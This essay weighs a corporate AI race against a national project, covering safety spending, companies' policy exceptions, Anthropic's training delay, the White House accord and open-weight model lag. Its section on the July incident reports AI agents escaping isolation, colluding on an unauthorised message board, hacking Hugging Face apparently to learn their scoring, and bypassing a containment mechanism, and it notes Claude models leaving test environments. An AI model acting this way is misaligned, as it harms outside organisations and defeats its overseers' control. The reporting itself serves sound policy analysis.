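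A short description of the company's executive in the prompt could reverse the effect of falling behind. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano with no description chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described the executive as keen on risk, the model chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading. Adding more players did not consistently make the models more or less careful.

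Game theory did not predict either group's behaviour well. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, successful strategies spread through a population. At its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 98 percent of the time with a 60 percent cap and 2 percent of the time with a 90 percent cap, but human behaviour barely changed between the two. In one version of the story, Qwen2.5-7B never chose Unsafe at any level of risk.

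Results from language models are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave. They would matter more if a company let AI agents make decisions about its AI development, though the wording of the agents' instructions might then matter as much as the competition. The results from human players are more relevant, but the players only chose between two buttons, while an executive has months to decide, answers to a board and can hire people to reduce a risk.

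### What companies spend on safety

The best recent figure for safety investment is Anthropic's estimate that, in the single week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). About 12 percent went to research and development that AI systems carried out themselves.

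Gan assumes that companies in a dangerous race spend 5 percent of all their computing power on safety and 50 percent on making their AI more capable. Safety then gets about 9 percent of research computing, so Anthropic's figure is somewhat lower. The comparison is rough because a lot of safety work, such as reading transcripts or designing tests, needs people more than chips, and some research makes a model both safer and more useful. A company that decides for itself what counts as safety can also change the percentage without changing the work.

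Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace. That fits the claim that competition holds safety spending down, but it is weak evidence because almost any agreement to slow capability research would automatically raise safety's share.

Published research is easier to count than computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a clear downward trend in safety's share of what Anthropic publishes, and concludes that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its output around 2023. The paper also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more, which would lower the percentage even if safety research had not shrunk. Publication counts may also overstate safety's share of all research, because rivalry gives companies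 a reason to keep capability research secret.

Testing time is even harder to track. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its newest models from several months to a few days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone whether the tests became worse. Comparable figures for safety staff are also missing. Headcounts would mean little without an agreed definition of safety staff, since an engineer who builds filters against misuse and a researcher who studies deception in models do very different jobs.

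*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. In its example disclosure, a hypothetical company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 4 percent for all other research.

Competition is one reason the data are so poor. METR, an outside evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A merged national project would have no domestic rivals, but it would have foreign ones, and military secrecy might hide even more.

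### An outside review of Anthropic's safety case

Spending figures would not show whether the safety work succeeds. In an October 2026 review, METR looked at that more directly by examining Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have stopped them. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also believed that monitoring inside the company was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

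This kind of reassurance is temporary, because each more capable model weakens the main reason for it. The same would be true in a government project that used the same methods. The review is also evidence about a company that many observers regard as one of the more careful. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

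On the other hand, Anthropic let an outside group examine its claims and publish an unflattering verdict. Low spending and weak monitoring could also have causes other than competition. Monitoring methods may be weak because nobody has invented better ones, in which case a company without rivals would have the same problem, though perhaps more time to solve it.

### What companies promise to do if a rival moves first

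The companies' written policies give better evidence of competitive pressure, because some companies state in them how they would respond to a less careful rival. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival had released such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

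Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar exception in 2025. It allowed the company to relax its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promised to delay development if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

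These clauses follow the same logic as the undercutting claim, and they resemble how people played in the experiment, where a player who saw a rival choose Unsafe was more likely to do the same. They show that companies expect rivals to give them reason to weaken safeguards and have prepared for it, but they don't prove that a company has ever weakened a particular safeguard for that reason.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose, on an invented scale of 0 to 10, that OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 and another company releases a similar system with safeguards at 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3 and still meet the requirement. The only other condition is that the change must not add to the overall risk, and OpenAI judges that itself. However, if a dangerous capability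 is already available to everyone, a strict safeguard at one company may drive away customers without protecting anyone.

Some of Anthropic's statements set a firmer limit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and says in the same sentence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had earlier raised the idea of a worldwide pause, which the company said could hold only if the leading developers joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

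A national project could remove the domestic exceptions, since one authority would set the safeguards for all its teams. But a government that feared losing to China would have the same reason to write an exception for foreign rivals.

### Can competition raise safety?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company can change how the whole industry behaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. His answer is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability.

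The mechanism Amodei describes in his later essay works mainly through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the companies whose offers they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and adds that rivals can adopt published safety methods directly.

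This is plausible. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, and the formal models mostly leave such pressures out. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of the company's pretraining loss over several years. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki suggested that companies could adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their AI. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan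 2026), calling this "responding in kind" and noting that companies rarely share such data.

One disclosure clearly prompted another here. But publishing past pretraining losses is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. The figures also miss part of what makes a model dangerous. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems.

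Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside human control. With few exceptions, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Rivalry may have encouraged them to take part, since a company that refused would have stood out, but they may also have wanted to know how large the risk was.

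A third example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and according to Amodei, the White House accord later that month advocated similar steps for the whole industry. If other companies follow, part of the credit will belong to Anthropic's example and part to the government.

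Rivals can also examine each other's failures. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, Amodei cited it as one of two reasons for slowing the whole industry. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and urged every developer to act as if the incident had been its own. A national project that merged the companies would lose this outside scrutiny. A researcher who disliked the project's safety practices would also find it harder to move to a more careful competitor, because the main competitors would all be abroad.

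*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's overall strategy deeply flawed but accepts some of the argument, saying that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The main difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that a leading company has more influence over the others, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The race to the top should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little, such as publishing a measurement or inviting an evaluator. Slowing down is expensive, and rivals cannot easily tell whether a company has done it. Competition may therefore improve testing and disclosure without getting companies to slow down. In Gan's model, a race stays dangerous even when every company spends far more on safety.

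### Anthropic's training delay

A company that slows down alone gives up time, which is more valuable than data. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and wanted the time mainly to protect the model weights better and to improve alignment.

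Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic to delay its training run. That makes the delay a better test of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's response to the July incident, because a company that stops after an accident may be protecting itself from further damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It also said it would extend the delay if necessary.

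So the most extreme form of the undercutting claim, that competition makes any costly restraint impossible, is false. It is less clear how much this restraint achieved. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

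Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The delay applied to one large training run, while Anthropic's other research continued. During such a delay, researchers can use the company's existing models to look for better methods, then apply what they find when training starts.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total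 delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with every new model and each postponement holds back the next generation. During each wait, though, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates come from a model of a process that nobody has yet fully observed, and they measure only time. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft, and better alignment could prevent an accident, even if the next dangerous capability arrives only three days later than it otherwise would. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much security or alignment has improved.

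It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gave up. The commenter Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use the computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter answered that a sham delay would be a serious breach and that an employee would probably expose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify.

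It is too early to know whether Anthropic's rivals will use the six weeks to catch up or will delay training runs of their own. The choice may depend on how safe each company believes itself to be. In the same discussion under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley gave an example of why Anthropic might refuse to stop completely. If it thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, but a 60 percent chance when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a mistake. The rival may believe the same about itself, in which case both continue, although at least one of them must be wrong. American and Chinese officials in charge of national projects could reason the same way.

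This kind of restraint also depends on having a lead over competitors. CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to do alignment research until its lead is gone. On present trends, CA23 forecasts a lead of less than a month, which is shorter than the delay Anthropic has just announced.

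## Why light oversight may give way to rules or state control

A company can hold back on its own only while it has a lead over its competitors, so people who want the whole industry to slow down usually ask the government to require it. Barnett and Scher expect the government to step in whether or not anyone asks, mainly because advanced AI will be so important to national security.

Governments can step in in several ways, and some take far more control away from the companies than others:

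| Form of state involvement | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies promise to follow certain practices and can stop at any time | Six companies have signed a White House accord |
| Contract | The government attaches conditions to what it buys | Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on terms |
| Leverage | Officials use their other powers to put pressure on a company | The Pentagon has named Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
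| Binding rule | A law limits what companies may do and punishes those that break it | California has a transparency law, but Congress has set no limits on development |
| Takeover | The government owns or directs the development of AI | None |

Strict federal rules and a government takeover of the laboratories would both end light oversight. But a law requiring safety tests would be weak evidence that a takeover will eventually follow.

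### Why national security could draw governments in

Barnett and Scher doubt that officials will leave AI to company boards once it can help design weapons. At that point, a government will want to know what the companies have built, stop foreign spies from stealing it and perhaps keep some capabilities for itself.

To predict when this will happen, they suggest identifying which abilities officials would insist on controlling alone, then forecasting when AI will have them. One candidate is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at the level rated "critical" in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework. They also ask how much the United States would extend its lead by pooling its companies' computing power. If the lead would grow a lot, officials have a reason to merge the companies even if none has done anything wrong.

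A government that takes an interest in AI for these reasons could still respond in different ways. One official who fears China might want to merge the companies, while another might leave them alone because a merger could cause a year of confusion. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium on AI development and warned about China. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. Barnett and Scher expect worries about national security to end light oversight, but for Johnson they were a reason to keep it.

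### Three endings for the company race

Barnett and Scher doubt that any of the three endings they sketched for the company race would work.

In one scenario, American companies get so far ahead that the United States can force other countries to accept limits on AI. This is the same plan as the national project's, except that private companies are largely in charge. Barnett and Scher object that it carries similar risks of war and misalignment.

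American companies could instead develop defences good enough to stop other people's AI from doing much harm, an approach known as defensive acceleration. The defences would have to arrive quickly and work against every kind of weapon. Barnett and Scher doubt that they would, because they expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use than to defend against. Threats of retaliation could not make up for missing defences, since a suicide terrorist has little to lose.

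The remaining outcome is an international agreement. The United States and China would monitor each other's AI development closely enough to know that neither was building superintelligence or seeking a decisive strategic advantage, and both would slowly make their systems more capable. Barnett and Scher object that nobody can yet write the central rule, which would have to allow more capable AI but forbid misaligned AI, because nobody can reliably tell the two apart with current methods. If one side caught the other cheating, the agreement could collapse into threats of sabotage. If it held, the two countries would eventually build superintelligence anyway, with no clear idea of what comes next.

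The objections depend on alignment and defence both being hard, so anyone optimistic about both will find them much weaker. They also set a demanding standard. The world has lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades without an agreed plan for how that situation ends, and a company race might also get by without one. Barnett and Scher would presumably answer that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could improve itself.

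Even an optimist should expect the state's role to grow, however, because each of the three endings would probably replace light oversight with heavier control. Companies cannot impose terms on foreign countries without the government's military power. Defensive acceleration would work better with strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials and equipment, which Barnett and Scher say would need much more government involvement. And only governments can sign and enforce a treaty.

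### The July incident and the White House accord

The events of 2026 are a fair test of the prediction because the Trump administration started out hostile to regulation. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that he did so without a livestream or public ceremony.

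The following month, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During the test, agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barnett and Scher call this kind of incident a warning shot. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

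Companies other than OpenAI had such problems too. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident that happened during testing.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In the accord they commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

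- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and use, and that stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them

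The incidents clearly influenced the accord, but few of its measures are new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading companies already had internal controls, and that these did not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

The accord also contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open whether to turn the four layers into law later. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled.

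The companies agreed on deadlines in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, when the companies also "aim" to have held a first board review. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed these dates with the companies. Putting an intelligence chief in that role suggests that the administration regards frontier AI as a security matter, as Barnett and Scher predicted.

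Gan applies the economic model described earlier to the accord and concludes that it would not slow the race. Each company still decides how much computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, so it gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but the companies would respond by going faster because speed would be less dangerous. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's baseline would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, the companies raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. The faster race thus cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

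An auditor could also find a specific flaw and persuade a board to stop a release. The model omits this possibility, and Gan acknowledges that it cannot show how well the accord's monitoring and oversight will work. But the companies do not have to publish their auditors' findings, so outsiders may never learn whether a company ignored a warning. This is a concern with OpenAI. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

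### California's suit

California responded more forcefully than the federal government. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

Even without a new law, a judgment or settlement can cost a company money and force it to change its practices. If California wins its lawsuit, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents better, including those that never signed the accord. But courts act after the harm, often years later. Damages also cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them.

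### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government's harshest action against an AI company in 2026 arose from a dispute over military use, not from unsafe AI. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows it to keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

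The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

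This dispute supports part of Barnett and Scher's argument, because AI became important to the military and the state used its power to get what it wanted. But it wanted to remove a company's restrictions on the use of AI, so more state involvement does not necessarily mean more caution. A national project might therefore be no safer than the companies.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to companies other than Anthropic, since every developer that trains and updates a model can influence it. A military worried about this could buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them, or insist on contracts that give it full control of the versions it uses. It could also build its own models, which would be a step towards a national project. So far, the Pentagon has acted as a demanding customer and has not tried to direct what Anthropic builds.

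### Proposals for binding rules

Many people inside the companies want the government to do more. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic were among the 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who in July signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. The signatories said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

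This request was for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, which may explain why so many people signed it. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in September and called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that every company accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Saunders quotes Sacks as replying to Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier".

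Sacks has a point, since nothing stops a company from slowing down, but he ignores the companies' reason for not doing so alone. An agreement to slow down together could violate competition law. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards promised in the accord may raise antitrust concerns. US authorities judge some joint standard-setting case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition, and they would presumably scrutinize an agreement to delay new products more closely. According to Saunders, Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill that the companies wanted. However, the bill due for a House vote that week was about who pays for the electricity infrastructure the companies need.

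In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors in a rapid cycle. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training runs and releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

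OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They reasoned that even if alignment succeeds, something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit large companies because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $25 million could not pay. The objection is weaker if the law covers only the most capable models, which few start-ups train. Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen point out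 that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download some and remove the safeguards.

The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but does not want the industry to police itself. Sacks also distrusts Amodei's motives but wants fewer rules, whereas Karpf wants someone other than Amodei to set them.

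Some people think the proposal asks for too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law would not be enough. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

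Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Public opposition therefore does not explain the lack of new laws. But people who want guardrails may not agree on any particular bill, and the leaders of the governing party preferred to work with the companies. The accord contains weaker, voluntary versions of the first three of Amodei's five elements and nothing on speed.

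A new Congress meets in January 2027, and Newsweek found bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches waiting in committees. Barnett and Scher gave no date for the end of light oversight, so a year and a half without a federal law does not refute them. But it shows that governments can see AI gain military importance and cause a serious incident without changing who makes the decisions.

### Is a takeover inevitable?

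Some writers expect the US government to do more than regulate. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that it would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But the programme would largely give AI companies long-term contracts and funding, which did not require the state to own them.

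No event in 2026 comes close to a government takeover of AI development. The most far-reaching demand from Congress that Newsweek reports is Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which would stop the work rather than transfer it to the government.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also misleading in one respect, because in 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry to take over. Today's AI companies have customers and investors, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $3.4 trillion at the valuations Basu reported ($1.4 trillion and $2 trillion respectively), which is more than a tenth of annual US economic output. A president could not easily avoid this cost by decree. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the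 country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

The government may be able to control the companies without owning them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that Washington was more likely to gain control gradually, through oversight, security requirements and contracts, than by nationalising the companies outright. The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The administration already has an informal say over releases, has demanded incident reports and has punished a supplier that set its own terms. None of these steps required a new law from Congress, and officials could take many more like them.

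Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a more general reason to doubt that a sudden state takeover is coming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to train its staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If they are right, governments will face a long series of separate problems that existing agencies can deal with, and may never reach a point where a takeover is the only option. They urge governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

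This is more convincing for medicine or office work than for security. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not depend on anyone adopting them. In another example, VandeHei and Allen describe how unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts say the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. A more practical attack could give a government days to respond instead of years. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence.

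A state takeover is therefore possible but far from inevitable. The most plausible trigger would be a crisis, such as a war or an attack with many deaths, that convinced both parties in Congress that private control was intolerable. Without one, the cost, the law and the lack of any political movement for state ownership make rules and informal pressure more likely.

### Would binding rules end the company-led arrangement?

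A law that let officials block training runs would end light oversight, because a company's board would no longer have the final say over them. Companies would still lead development, because they would own their models, raise their own money and choose what to try next. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to submit new medicines to federal regulators before selling them, and they are still private and competitive.

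Whether such rules would also make the arrangement more stable depends on what they limit. Gan points out that writing the accord's four layers into law would make them compulsory but still let each company go as fast as it likes, so the pressure to undercut rivals would remain. A speed limit for every company would address that pressure directly. Each company could still gain by secretly breaking the limit, so the one in Amodei's outline would work only with the embedded evaluators.

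Even a well-enforced limit might not provide enough time. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Lifland's group thinks a delay of years is necessary. Rules like these could make competition among American companies orderly and still leave the outcome unsafe.

American law also does not bind Chinese developers. If they caught up while American companies waited, Congress would face pressure to repeal the speed limit or to replace the companies with a project that could move faster. A longer delay would increase that pressure. An agreement with China would relieve it, but the two governments have made only a little progress toward one. Amodei mentions steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

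Regulation could make a later government takeover easier, but it could also make one less likely. Evaluators inside every company and the legal power to stop training would give the government much of the information and authority it needs to run the work itself. They would also give it less reason to take over, since it could prevent what it feared most without owning the companies. The federal government had regulated American railways for thirty years when President Wilson took control of them in December 1917. He did so because the country had gone to war and the railways could not keep up with demand. The government returned them to their owners in 1920, under a law that regulated them more closely than before.

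## How dangerous capabilities spread under each arrangement

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high for the corporate race and low for a national project, the widest gap among the risks they compare. A terrorist or criminal who wants a dangerous AI capability can download a published model, steal a model or the research behind it, or pay for access to a model with weak safeguards. Barnett and Scher also worry about the spread of models that can do AI research, even if those models can't help with weapons directly. Such models let more groups work at the frontier, which makes it harder to get all of them to stop.

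### Open release

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Businesses and researchers like such models because they can run them privately, adapt them and pay only for the computing power. But a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

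The most capable models are still closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. Defenders can use the time that open-weight models take to catch up to prepare. To measure this lag, AISI tested hacking ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, it got about as far through a 32-step attack as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

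Other researchers have found similar delays. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tracks general capability, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private tests.

| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
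| AISI, simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. Individual models can also be much further behind in hacking than in other skills. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent overall in an assessment by American and British government testers, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But AISI found that the delay, which was 6 to 10 months during most of 2025,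 had since shrunk, and open-weight models are cheap to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

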